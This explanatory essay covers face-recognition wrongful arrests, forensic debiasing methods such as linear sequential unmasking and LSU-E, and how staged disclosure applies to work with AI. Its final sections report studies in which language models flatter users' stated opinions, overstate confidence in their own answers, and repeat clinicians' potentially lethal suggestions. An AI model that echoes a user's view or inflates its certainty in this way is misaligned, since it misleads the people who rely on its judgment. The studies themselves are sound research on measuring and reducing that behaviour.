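According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police had a policy of treating face recognition results only as leads, not as proof of identity. Such policies are common. British police chiefs have a similar rule, and the Pinellas sheriff's office says its training includes the same point. Fargo allegedly had no policy, but the arrests of Osorio, Dillon and Choudhury suggest that having one is not enough to prevent mistaken arrests.

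One weakness is that these policies rarely make clear what counts as corroboration. If a policy forbids arrests based solely on a match, an officer can comply by adding almost anything. Thames Valley Police had a visual assessment, the Fargo investigators had Lipps's social media pictures, and the police in Dillon's case had a line-up. In each case the extra evidence was another judgment of how alike two people looked. An officer could sincerely believe that it confirmed the match.

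A stricter policy could require at least one piece of evidence that does not depend on appearance and might have cleared the suspect, such as bank records, phone locations or work schedules. Some crimes leave little such evidence, so it would sometimes prevent police from arresting a guilty person. In the cases of Lipps and Osorio, however, location evidence existed and ended the prosecutions.

Warnings also tend to disappear as a result moves from one person to the next. The analyst who runs the search may know that it produced only a lead, but the detective may see just a name and a percentage, and the judge may see the word "match". Training the analyst does not prevent this. Police could attach the probe image, the full candidate list and the warning to every warrant application. New Jersey lawmakers are considering a related bill that would limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

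It can also be unclear who is responsible for enforcing the policy. Fargo's police chief pointed to the prosecutors who filed the charges, and the Pinellas sheriff's office pointed to the officer who made the arrest. When a complaint reached Thames Valley Police, an officer told Choudhury there was no need to raise it as a lesson for the wider organization, because senior officers were already reviewing the use of face recognition. A match may go unchecked before an arrest if each person involved assumes that another will check it.

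A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet allows only algorithms that NIST has evaluated. It also requires a minimum accuracy for all demographic groups, but leaves the figure blank for each agency to fill in. A better algorithm should produce fewer false matches, but it won't stop an officer from treating one as proof. The policy's requirement to keep records of every examination might help more with that problem, because a defense lawyer could use the records to find out what the search returned.

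Lead-only policies may still prevent many wrongful arrests. When a detective receives a match, checks the person's alibi and drops the matter, there is no lawsuit and usually no news report. To measure a policy's effect, researchers would have to compare the outcomes of similar matches in departments with and without it.

### What the cases cannot show

These cases don't show how often face recognition leads to wrongful arrests. CBS News refers to more than a dozen in recent years, but that counts only the ones that became public, and nobody knows how many searches American police have made. With 15 known cases, the rate would be about 1 in 67,000 searches if police made a million searches and every wrongful arrest became public. If they made 100,000 searches and only a tenth of the wrongful arrests became public, the rate would be about 1 in 670, a hundred times higher.

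British police count their searches but have no reliable count of errors. Choudhury's arrest became public because he complained and shared his documents with journalists.

The accused in the known cases could probably also prove their innocence more easily than most people who are misidentified. Lipps was more than 1,200 miles from the crime, Dillon more than 300 and Choudhury about 100. Someone who lives near the scene and was at home alone may have no way to show the software was wrong. They might plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence, and the case would then appear in the records as a success for face recognition.

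*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes the arrest of an innocent man in Jacksonville, whom the article calls Nick. A judge ordered officials to expunge the case, though one police report survived. Expungement protects people like Nick and Dillon from the lasting effects of a false accusation, but it can also remove proven errors from the records, which makes them harder for researchers to count.

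Systematic reviews of past cases can find hidden errors. After the Mayfield case, the FBI began to review earlier identifications from computer searches of digital prints, as well as the cases of prisoners facing execution whose convictions or sentences may have depended on its fingerprint work, according to the Justice Department's *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses*. Detroit also agreed to audit cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. Such reviews can miss errors when no better evidence exists, but they do not depend on the accused having a good alibi or a lawyer.

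The cases also can't show whether face recognition makes wrongful arrests more common overall. Witnesses and detectives misidentified people long before police had the software, and a correct lead may sometimes clear an innocent suspect. The cases can't isolate the cause of any one arrest either. The officers in Choudhury's case might have rejected his picture if they hadn't known that the software had selected it, or they might have made the same mistake.

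## Linear sequential unmasking, step by step

FBI examiners changed their reading of the Madrid fingerprint after they saw Brandon Mayfield's prints. Linear sequential unmasking (LSU) is designed to prevent this. An examiner studies the evidence from the crime scene and records a judgment before seeing the suspect's sample or other information that could influence that judgment. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI laboratory began to emphasize this order more partly because of the official findings on the Mayfield case.

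### The first proposal, for DNA

In December 2007 a group of scientists and lawyers met in Washington to discuss how analysts' expectations affect DNA results. Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, then proposed that laboratories work in this order:

1. The analyst works out which alleles (variants of a genetic marker) the crime-scene sample contains, how many people contributed to it, and how likely it is that the test missed some alleles.
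2. The analyst writes down which alleles would include or exclude someone as a contributor.
3. If the sample should contain a particular person's DNA, such as the victim's in a sexual assault, the analyst sees that person's profile and works out what remains for the unknown contributor.
4. The laboratory calculates how common people who fit that description are.
5. The analyst sees the suspect's profile and checks whether it fits.

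The fourth step prevents analysts from overstating how rare a match is. An analyst who already knows the suspect's profile may excuse a mismatch by deciding that the test missed an allele, but many other people would also match under that assumption. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people fit a strict reading of the sample, and 1 in 500 fit a reading that allows for a missing allele. An analyst who excuses the suspect's mismatch and still reports 1 in 10,000 makes the match look 20 times rarer than it is.

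Laboratories already interpret samples without a suspect's profile when police have no suspect and search a DNA database. Krane and colleagues therefore argued that laboratories could do the same in other cases.

### A comparison under LSU

The 2008 proposal let analysts freely change their first interpretation after seeing the suspect's profile, as long as they documented the changes. Several of the people who proposed it later decided this was too lenient. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues, 2015) kept the order of steps but added a record of the examiner's confidence and a limit on revisions.

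In a fingerprint comparison, the examiner starts with only the print from the crime scene, marks its features, and records how certain they are of each one. Dror and colleagues suggest a color code, with green for certain, yellow for less certain and red for questionable. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two. If the comparison reveals something overlooked or misread, the examiner can revise the first record, but only within limits.

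Dror and colleagues suggest several possible limits. To see how they differ, suppose an examiner has marked 20 features. After seeing the suspect's print, the examiner wants to remove one green feature and one red one, and add two new ones.

| Rule | What happens to the four changes |
|---|---|
| Document every change (the 2008 rule) | All four go ahead |
| Change no more than 10% of the features | Two go ahead |
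| Add features but never remove them | The two additions go ahead |
| Restrict changes to confident judgments | The red feature can go, but removing the green one requires a blind review by another examiner, or is forbidden |

A fixed limit applies equally to trivial and decisive corrections. The rule against removing features would have given little protection in the Mayfield case, because the FBI relied on features that the culprit's finger did not have. The confidence rule seems better because it focuses on the changes that most need an explanation, but it leaves open how to handle the two additions, which have no earlier rating.

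An examiner could also get around the confidence rule by marking nearly everything as questionable. As a partial remedy, Dror and colleagues suggest that when the first record contains many low-confidence judgments, several examiners assess the print independently and agree on a reading before any of them sees the suspect's print.

### The three criteria of LSU-E

LSU suits comparisons between two samples, but a pathologist or a crime scene investigator often has no second sample to hide. LSU also does little about ordinary inconsistency. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time.

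In 2021 Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka therefore proposed LSU-Expanded (LSU-E), which covers any kind of forensic decision and all the information that an examiner might receive. A laboratory decides in advance what the examiner should see, and in what order, by considering three properties of each piece of information:

- Biasing power is how strongly the information could push the examiner towards a particular conclusion.
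- Objectivity is how little its meaning depends on the beliefs, feelings or knowledge of the person interpreting it.
- Relevance is how essential it is to the examiner's task.

The examiner starts with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For example, *Biased and Biasing* recommends that a detective watch camera recordings before reading eyewitness statements.

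The criteria can conflict. A suspect's fingerprint has strong biasing power, but the comparison requires it, so the examiner should see it late. A confession also has strong biasing power but is irrelevant to the comparison, so the examiner should never see it.

### Filling in the worksheet

Quigley-McBride and colleagues designed a worksheet to help laboratories apply these criteria. For each piece of information, the person filling it in notes what the information is and where it came from, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings, and describes how the laboratory will limit its influence. Low ratings are better on all three scales, so the second and third scales in effect measure subjectivity and irrelevance.

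The table applies the worksheet to the Mayfield case, using the ratings that Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest for each type of information.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print from the bag of detonators | 1 | 3 | 1 | Analyze it first and record the result |
| Mayfield's prints | 4 | 4 | 1 | Show them only after that |
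| Ranking and scores from the database search | 4 | 4 | 3 | Shuffle the candidates, and reveal the ranking after an initial conclusion |
| First examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 | Hide it from the second examiner |
| Mayfield's religion and former client | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withhold it |

Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that another analyst run the search and shuffle the results so that the main examiner doesn't see the ranking. A main examiner who later sees the ranking and changes their conclusion must document and justify the change.

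Some of these measures would probably have done little to prevent the FBI's error. Terry Green, the first examiner, marked the print before the search, and the FBI revised its reading later, so limiting revisions would have helped more than requiring that order alone. Shuffling the list would have mattered less, because Mayfield was only fourth on it. Quigley-McBride and colleagues write that the examiners knew Mayfield was on an FBI watch list, but Green said he knew no such details when he made the identification. Withholding this information might have helped more in April, when the laboratory reconsidered its conclusion.

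The ratings don't determine what to do. If a laboratory withheld everything with a biasing power of 4 or more, the examiner would never see Mayfield's prints. Adding up the three ratings doesn't work either. The database ranking may be useful, but it gets the same total, 11, as the knowledge that an analysis is key to someone's case (5, 1 and 5), which is completely irrelevant. Quigley-McBride and colleagues say that laboratories might set cut-offs but don't propose any values. A cut-off based on irrelevance alone seems the most practical, since it would exclude only the last two rows of the table.

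Ratings of biasing power also do little to distinguish one irrelevant detail from another, because all seven kinds of case information listed, including confessions, alibis and a colleague's opinion, have a suggested rating of 4 or 5.

Who fills in the worksheet matters, because an examiner who gives a confession the worst rating for relevance has already read about it. Quigley-McBride and colleagues intend the worksheet mainly for the staff who receive the case, though they also suggest examiners could complete it as they work.

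### Case managers, blind verification and fillers

A case manager knows the details of a case and passes on only what the analyst needs. Krane and colleagues proposed that this person also decide what to test and how, because such choices can depend on the circumstances. For example, the material a stain is on may affect how to extract the DNA. They warned that a case manager might accidentally reveal something to the analyst, and suggested a formal barrier between the two roles.

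Case managers can withhold irrelevant information but not the suspect's sample, so laboratories need other ways to check the comparison. One is blind verification, in which a second examiner judges the evidence without knowing the first examiner's conclusion. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018), a summary of a research project on bloodstain and handwriting analysis, describes a broader version called blind re-examination. The first examiner may know about the case, but the second repeats the key judgments without any potentially biasing information.

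Leaving the first conclusion off the form is not always enough to hide it. If a laboratory sends only matches for verification, the request itself reveals that the first examiner found a match, as it would have in the Mayfield case. To prevent this, the laboratory could also send second examiners some exclusions and inconclusive results.

Two blind examiners can still make the same mistake. If each wrongly accepts 16% of non-matching pairs and their errors are independent, both will accept about 2.6% of them (0.16 × 0.16). But an innocent person's print that closely resembles the culprit's is likely to mislead both examiners, so the real figure would be higher.

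*Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes an evidence line-up, in which examiners must find the right sample among fillers, which are samples from people known to be innocent. Suppose an examiner receives six prints and doesn't know which one is the suspect's. If the suspect is innocent and the examiner guesses, the examiner will pick a filler five times out of six, and the laboratory will know that the choice is wrong. If the examiner had only the suspect's print to compare, the same guess would look like an identification.

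Fillers also address a bias that remains even when examiners know nothing about a case. Krane and colleagues cite a study of four crime laboratories in which, on average, more than 90% of results linked a suspect to the crime scene or the victim. Examiners used to such results may expect a match before they look. Most of the prints in a line-up don't match, so examiners have less reason to expect a match.

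Quigley-McBride and colleagues lower the biasing power of a comparison from 4 to 2 when it is a line-up with fillers, because examiners then require more evidence before declaring a match. In signal detection terms this is a change in criterion, so examiners may also miss some true matches. If a database search selected the suspect, the fillers need to resemble the crime-scene print about as closely as the suspect's print does. Otherwise the suspect's print stands out, as a lookalike would in a witness line-up whose fillers don't resemble the culprit.

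### Tests of the method and its parts

Direct evidence that the full procedure works is scarce. The 2015 letter on LSU and the 2022 article on the worksheet both rely on experiments on bias, and neither includes a trial of its own procedure. CSAFE, the American research center that funded the worksheet, quotes Quigley-McBride as still inviting laboratories to join the worksheet's "initial testing". ISHI's *Implementation of Information Management Tools in DNA Casework Workshop* already offers DNA analysts practice with an LSU-E worksheet.

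The case for withholding irrelevant information is strongest, because a confession can't sway an examiner who never hears about it. To the extent that the earlier experiments on confessions and alibis show an effect, they therefore support using case managers. They provide less support for sequencing, which delays information the examiner will eventually see.

Evidence is mixed on whether seeing a suspect's print changes how people read the one from the crime scene. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a 2011 study of fingerprint experts in which it did. Dror and colleagues mention an FBI study in which one false identification involved substantial changes to the examiner's first reading. But in a 2007 study by Schiffer and Champod, neither a known print nor case information affected how 48 forensic science students analyzed prints. Students may differ from experts, and a single false identification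 can't show how often revisions lead to errors.

A small experiment by Larry Miller, published in 1984, tested two measures together. Twelve people trained in document examination compared the signatures on three forged checks with handwriting samples. Six of them received samples from one suspect, along with potentially biasing information. The other six received samples from three suspects, without that information. None of the suspects had forged the checks.

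According to Krane and colleagues, four of the six people in the first group wrongly identified the suspect, one was undecided, and one correctly eliminated the suspect. All six in the second group eliminated all three suspects. If the four false identifications had been distributed at random among the 12 people, all four would have been in the first group only 3% of the time.

That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the missing information or the additional samples made the difference. The experiment also had no guilty suspects, so a procedure that merely made examiners reluctant to identify anyone would have done just as well.

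### The dispute over sequencing alone

Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, tested sequencing without the other parts of LSU-E. They asked 308 people, most with no experience of assessing criminals, to judge how likely a fictional rapist was to reoffend. Participants first used his age and criminal record to complete part of a standard checklist. Everyone then learned that the correct result was below-average risk, and said whether their assessment was the same, higher or lower.

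Some participants also read details that the checklist did not require, such as the man's lack of empathy for the victim. They read these either before using the checklist or after learning its result.

| When people read the extra details | Completed the checklist correctly | Departed from its result in their own assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 81% | 48% |
| Before using the checklist | 68% | 76% |
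| After learning its result | 77% | 72% |

Nearly everyone who departed from the result thought the risk was higher. The extra details clearly influenced people, and delaying them made little difference. The data were about 7.5 times more probable if sequencing had no effect than if it reduced the bias, but this ratio fell to 2.75 when Oberlader and Verschuere excluded people who had made mistakes on the checklist. The difference between 76% and 72% is also imprecise, and the data are compatible with a true benefit of up to about 16 percentage points.

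Kukucka, who helped develop LSU-E, and Adele Quigley-McBride, who helped develop its worksheet, published a critical commentary. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) summarize and respond to three of its criticisms in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*.

The first is that LSU-E requires laboratories to exclude irrelevant information rather than present it later. Oberlader and Verschuere reply that psychologists who assess offenders usually have to read the whole file and have little guidance on what is relevant. Both points seem right, so the experiment is a poor test of LSU-E for fingerprints, where a case manager can remove a confession from the file, but a better one for psychological assessments, for which DiCiro and Sreenivasan have proposed LSU-E.

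The second criticism is that real assessors don't learn the correct checklist result. Oberlader and Verschuere explain that they gave it to participants so that everyone would start from the same point. But this feedback may have hidden a benefit of sequencing. The checklist was completed correctly by 79% of people who had not yet read the extra details, compared with 68% of those who had. That difference is only borderline significant, and the longer text may have distracted people. If the difference is real, sequencing protected the first judgment, and the feedback then removed the advantage.

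The third is that the experiment couldn't show how each person's assessment changed as new information arrived. Oberlader and Verschuere accept this, and agree that researchers should test the complete procedure, including the documentation of changes, with experts.

Some departures from the checklist may not have been biases. Oberlader and Verschuere defined information as irrelevant if the checklist didn't need it, but German law also requires experts to consider the individual case. Almost half of the people who saw no extra details still disagreed with the checklist.

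### Whether to wait for better evidence

Critics objected that the proposal lacked evidence as soon as Krane and colleagues made it. The biologist Jeffrey Wells pointed out that nobody knew how often bias affected DNA analysis, so laboratories that adopted the procedure could not tell whether it had helped. Brent Ostrum, a Canadian document examiner, added that many of the supporting studies had used students, and that fingerprint experts had mostly changed their answers towards exclusion. Ostrum feared that a premature solution might cause worse problems than the bias.

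Krane and colleagues replied that false exclusions matter too, because they can let guilty people go free. They also noted that one of the 48 judgments in Dror and Charlton's experiment had changed from an exclusion to an identification, and they considered that rate, about 2%, high enough to justify action. This is weak support, since a single changed answer could easily be ordinary inconsistency.

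Their better argument is that the procedure takes little effort and the errors it might prevent are serious. Other sciences routinely use blind methods without first proving that each group of researchers is biased. But Wells's complaint is still reasonable, because adopting a procedure doesn't show that it works. Laboratories could adopt sequencing and count how often examiners revise their first judgments, in which direction, and whether the revisions are correct in test cases with known answers.

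### Cost and small laboratories

Krane and colleagues wrote that sequential unmasking has "virtually no cost". This is plausible for changing the order of work, since an examiner has to analyze both samples anyway. It is less plausible for the companion measures, because a case manager and a second examiner take up staff time and someone has to find suitable fillers.

The problem is worse in a small laboratory, where the only fingerprint examiner may also have collected the prints at the scene. Quigley-McBride and colleagues say a coworker can filter the information if there is no case manager. An examiner who works alone can record a judgment of the crime-scene print before opening the file with the suspect's print, but this doesn't protect against the influence of what the examiner already knows. Small laboratories could also exchange cases for blind verification.

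A laboratory could save money by reserving the more expensive measures for difficult evidence, which seems most vulnerable to bias. The confidence ratings in the first record, which the examiner would make before knowing whether the suspect's sample matched, would help identify difficult evidence.

### Disputes over relevance

People can disagree about what an examiner needs to know. After George Floyd died under a police officer's knee in 2020, the pathologist who performed the autopsy declined to watch the widely seen video beforehand, to avoid bias. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, argue that the events before a death in custody are a pivotal starting point for an autopsy, and that investigators should not ignore them at any stage. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* instead puts the body first in forensic pathology in general, because it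 is objective, relevant and minimally biasing.

A pathologist could partly satisfy both by examining the outside of the body, recording the findings, and then watching the video before deciding which internal examinations to perform. The video would inform the choice of tests without affecting the first observations. This resembles the distinction in toxicology between choosing drug tests and reading their results. The distinction matters more in an autopsy than in a fingerprint comparison, because a pathologist can't always redo a step that should have been done differently.

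Freeman and Strömmer propose a further check, in which investigators imagine the same death with different people, such as a large Black man kneeling on the neck of a slight white woman, and ask whether they would reach the same conclusion. If the conclusion changes, the identities have influenced it. This could reveal a bias that nobody thought to put on a worksheet, but investigators who already know the real case may find it hard to answer honestly.

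### Visible influence is not always prevented

Dror and colleagues acknowledge that documenting a change does not rule out bias as its cause. It only makes that possibility easier to see, because a defense expert can then compare the first record with the final one and ask why a feature disappeared after the examiner saw the suspect's print.

Recording an early judgment might also affect the later one, as early ratings of guilt seemed to do in the experiment with Polish criminal cases.

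Courts may put too much trust in the procedure. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony when they heard that the expert had followed procedures to reduce bias. That is reasonable if the procedures work. But an examiner could follow the prescribed order, change a correct first judgment because of the suspect's sample, and still seem more credible to a jury. To judge the result, the court would need to see what the examiner wrote before and after seeing the sample, not just hear that the laboratory uses LSU.

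## Applying staged disclosure to human-AI work

Linear sequential unmasking protects forensic examiners' judgments from bias by controlling what they see and when. Staged disclosure can also help people who work with AI, but the task determines whether information should be withheld from the person or the model. In a face search, the software's scores and the candidates' police records can bias the human reviewer. A language model that is told the user's opinion may repeat it as if it had reached it independently.

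Each step in the two protocols below has a label showing what kind of support it has. "Tested" means an experiment on a similar task measured the effect of the step, or of the information it withholds. "By analogy" means the support is from a different task, such as comparing fingerprints. "Untested" steps have neither kind of support. None of the studies described here tested either protocol as a whole.

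### A protocol for face searches

Stewart and Kukucka propose most of these steps, drawing on LSU-E and on research into eyewitness line-ups.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Judge the quality of the probe image before searching, and record which features are visible | By analogy, from fingerprints |
| 2. Have a colleague run the search and shuffle the candidates | By analogy, from fingerprints |
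| 3. Hide the scores and biographical details | Tested, on volunteers |
| 4. Compare one candidate at a time and record a verdict, with "none of them" allowed | By analogy, from eyewitness line-ups |
| 5. Reveal the scores and ranking | By analogy, from medicine |
| 6. Record any change of verdict and the reason for it | Untested |
| 7. Have a second reviewer repeat the comparison without knowing the first verdict | Tested, on volunteers |

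The quality check comes first because fingerprint examiners were more likely to accept an unsuitable print when they saw a candidate beside it. The reviewer could note any blur, the angle of the face, and which parts are hidden, along with every frame and edit the unit tried. If the reviewer recorded that only the left side of the face was visible, a later verdict that relies on the right ear needs an explanation.

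People still favor whichever face they see first after shuffling, but that face will no longer always be the software's top choice. The reviewer can see the scores again at step 5 because they carry some information about the faces. The reviewer should never see a criminal record, which is irrelevant to the comparison.

Offering a "none of them" option is not enough on its own. In both of Stewart and Kukucka's tasks, most participants picked an innocent man despite having that option. The researchers therefore suggest reminding reviewers that the culprit may be absent. They also suggest showing the candidates one at a time to discourage reviewers from settling for the closest likeness.

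Stewart and Kukucka propose adding fillers to the list, such as similar-looking people who died before the crime, to catch some of the wrong choices. If two of the ten faces on a list are fillers and a reviewer's mistakes fall evenly across the list, the unit would catch only a fifth of the mistakes. Over many searches, however, it could multiply the number it caught by five to estimate the total.

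Before reviewers see any scores, the unit should decide what a score can change. For example, a high score could send a rejected candidate to another reviewer but not turn a "no" into a "yes" by itself.

A colleague's verdict swayed volunteers about as much as a computer's did, which supports the blind check in step 7. Even with that check, a close lookalike could mislead both reviewers.

### A protocol for language models

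| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. Remove the operator's hypothesis from the material | Tested |
| 2. Ask a neutral question | Tested |
| 3. Record the answer, then ask for confidence in it as if someone else had written it | Tested |
| 4. Add relevant context in stages and record each change | Tested, with mixed results |
| 5. Repeat the question in a fresh session | Tested for bias, untested for drift in confidence |
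| 6. Pass on the uncertainty with the answer | Tested, mainly on one small model |

The argument for removing the hypothesis comes partly from medicine. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 published hospital cases to eight models, some at several reasoning settings, making 21 versions in total. Each version first received the case alone, then received it with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

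When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it in their own lists. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o dropped 29.8 points, while versions that reasoned at length generally dropped less. The models also repeated about a third of the clinician's suggestions that experts judged could lead to a patient's death.

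Sometimes the operator can't withhold the hypothesis, for example when a doctor wants a second opinion on a particular diagnosis. Lopez and colleagues tried telling three models that the clinician was unsure. This recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input and preserved the benefit of good input.

### Turning statements into questions

*Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a test of whether phrasing affects sycophancy. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then rewrote each as a statement, a belief or a firm conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to them, and other models graded the replies. The questions produced almost no sycophancy, while the other versions scored 24 percentage points higher.

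The researchers then had a model turn statements into questions before answering. This reduced sycophancy considerably more than telling the model to avoid it, especially when a separate model did the rewriting. An operator can also rewrite statements by hand, replacing "I believe this contract is void" with "Is this contract valid?"

The rewritten prompt should leave out the original statement. In Parikh's experiment, models agreed more often when the user announced a choice and then asked whether it was the better one, so adding a question after the opinion is not enough. A yes-or-no question may also reveal what the operator suspects. "What caused this fire?" reveals less than "Was this fire deliberate?", although UK AISI did not compare open questions with closed ones.

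The test covered single messages on topics without a clear factual answer, and it measured agreement, not stated confidence. It supports asking neutral questions to reduce flattery, but doesn't show that neutral questions make a model's confidence more accurate.

### Asking for confidence

A model may give a more accurate confidence rating if the operator presents its answer as someone else's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions with a proposed answer, which appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the answer appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers asked for the rating. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

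In the main test, the researchers proposed each of the four options in turn as the answer, so three-quarters of those answers were wrong and anything that lowered confidence would tend to improve calibration. But presenting the answer as the user's also improved calibration on questions without fixed options, so this is less of a concern.

To use this method, an operator can copy the answer into a new message and ask how likely it is to be correct. The message should not endorse the answer, because "I think the answer is B" might invite agreement. Even with the better method, the models remained overconfident. Their total confidence across the four options, which should be 100%, averaged between 135% and 243%.

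Asking for several estimates instead of one seems less promising. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) compared a single estimate with a weighted average of five estimates from the same reply. Of its 45 preregistered tests, some of which examined other questions, 11 found an effect in a consistent direction after allowing for missing answers. Only one effect was clearly large enough to matter, and it was harmful. An open-weight OpenAI model had learned that an event had happened, so the correct probability was close to 100%, but asking for five estimates moved its answer about 10 percentage points further from that value. The same request reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's error by about four points.

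In a later experiment, Jhang found that merely asking for weights increased three measures of error by two to four points. Using the weights instead of a plain average hardly changed the result. Five estimates from one reply influence each other, so they cannot replace five separate sessions.

### Adding context and starting again

Adding information in stages shows which item changed the answer. It can also improve accuracy, as when GPT-5.1 described an image before seeing misleading text about it. But staging doesn't always help. Asking GPT-4o to rate guilt early raised its final rating even when the early evidence favored the defendant.

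A long conversation might also affect confidence when nobody adds evidence or disagrees. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* tested this by asking three models to elaborate on their answers over five turns. Confidence did not rise as expected. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell by an average of three percentage points, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. With only 15 questions per model, the test could easily have missed a small effect.

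The paper suggests that periodically starting a new session may keep confidence closer to its original level, but it doesn't test this. It does report that calibration improved sharply when a model answered the same question repeatedly in separate sessions. However, the model carries nothing over from one session to another, so the improvement probably reflects a measurement problem.

There is better evidence that a fresh session can remove the influence of irrelevant information. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two models to make decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the prompt omitted the applicant's race and gender. The table shows the difference between the two answers for GPT-4.1 in log-odds, where zero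 means they were identical.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Average distance from its blind answer |
|---|---|
| Race and gender, with no special instruction | 3.85 |
| An instruction to ignore them | 4.64 |
| An instruction not to discriminate | 4.85 |
| A version without them, later in the same chat | 7.25 |
| An instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced the models' average preference for particular groups, but they moved individual answers further from the blind answers. Deleting the details later in the same chat did not help either, because the model could still read the original version. When the model received an answer from a fresh copy that had never seen the details, its own answer moved closer to the blind one than it was with no special instruction.

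Christian and Mazor also tested disputes, such as a disagreement between roommates about cleaning. The models favored whichever side the prompt labelled as the user's. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it favor the other side. For the fresh copies, the researchers replaced "my side" and "their side" with "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side".

GPT-4.1 adopted the fresh session's verdict 83% of the time when that verdict favored the user, but only 76% of the time when it didn't. An operator should therefore read the fresh session's answer directly and not ask the original session to choose between them. Both models in this study are old, and newer ones may handle the instructions better, but withholding a detail keeps it from swaying any model, old or new.

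A fresh session needs all the relevant evidence but must leave out the earlier answer and the operator's opinion. A new chat may not be fresh if the product carries over memories from previous ones. Running several sessions shows how much the answers vary. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs, which cut the repetition of the most dangerous suggestions from 32% to 5%. This filter could also remove good but unusual recommendations, and it can't remove an error that the clinician's input causes in most runs, so the clinician's hypothesis still needs to be left out of the input.

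### A worked example

In this invented example, an insurance investigator suspects that a shop owner set fire to the shop. The investigator gives a language model the fire officer's description of the damage, without mentioning this suspicion, and asks what caused the fire. The investigator then asks how likely it is that someone started it deliberately.

Before adding each new item, the investigator estimates its likelihood ratio for a deliberate fire. The third column shows the model's first answer updated with these ratios, assuming the items are independent given the cause.

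| Information added | Likelihood ratio | Justified probability of a deliberate fire | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the damage | – | – | 40% |
| A laboratory finds no trace of fuel | 1/3 | 18% | 20% |
| The owner had large debts | 2 | 31% | 35% |
| The investigator suspects the owner | 1 | 31% | 60% |
| Fresh session with all the evidence but not the suspicion | – | 31% | 33% |

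A probability of 40% means odds of 2 to 3. The laboratory result changes the odds to 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, a probability of 18%, and the debts change them to 2/9 × 2 = 4/9, or 31%. The investigator's suspicion adds no evidence, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 31%.

The model's answers stay close to the justified figures until the investigator reveals the suspicion. Its confidence then jumps by 25 points. The fresh session gives 33%, which suggests that pressure caused the jump, so the investigator should report about 33% rather than 60%.

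This does not prove that 33% is right, because the first answer or the estimated ratios could be wrong. An investigator who is convinced of the owner's guilt might also choose ratios that are too high, so a colleague could set them instead. If the claims manager will weigh the debts separately, the investigator should pass on the 20% figure from before the model was told about them, so that the manager doesn't count the debts twice.

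### How uncertainty disappears between steps

A careful assessment can still mislead if the next person or program receives only the conclusion. In the Dillon case, the "93% match" allegedly reached the investigating officer without its caveats.

Programs that pass work to each other can lose information about uncertainty in the same way. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, give the example of a model choosing what to search for on the web. It might assign its three possible queries probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, or of 36%, 34% and 30%. In both cases the search tool receives only the first query, with no sign of whether the choice was confident or nearly a tie. Later steps may then build on the results as if the choice had been certain, which Shi and colleagues call confidence laundering.

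The researchers tested what information a program needs to recognize a shaky answer. A very small model, Qwen-1.5B, answered each question 20 times using web searches. If its answers differed widely in meaning, the researchers classed the question as uncertain. A second program then tried to identify the uncertain cases from one of four kinds of information. The score in the table is the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen uncertain case as riskier than a randomly chosen stable one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

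| What the second program received | Score |
|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.62 |
| The answer and a numerical uncertainty score | 0.67 |
| The answer and a written description of the uncertainty | 0.79 |
| The answer and data from inside the first model | 0.87 |

The internal data worked best, but people can't read it, and companies often don't give outsiders access to it. A written note is more practical, and it did much better than a bare number, perhaps because it can explain what the doubt is about. These results come from one small model and one kind of task. In a separate comparison, adding an uncertainty signal also reduced the receiving model's overconfidence for every model tested.

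For a language model, the note could include the answer, its confidence before and after each stage, the best alternative, and how often fresh sessions gave the same answer. For a face search, it could include the probe image, the reviewer's first verdict, any later change, and the number of candidates. The next person should also be able to see what would count against the conclusion. A label such as "Possible match, not yet checked against the suspect's whereabouts" is harder to mistake for proof than "93% match".

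### Should the person or the AI go first?

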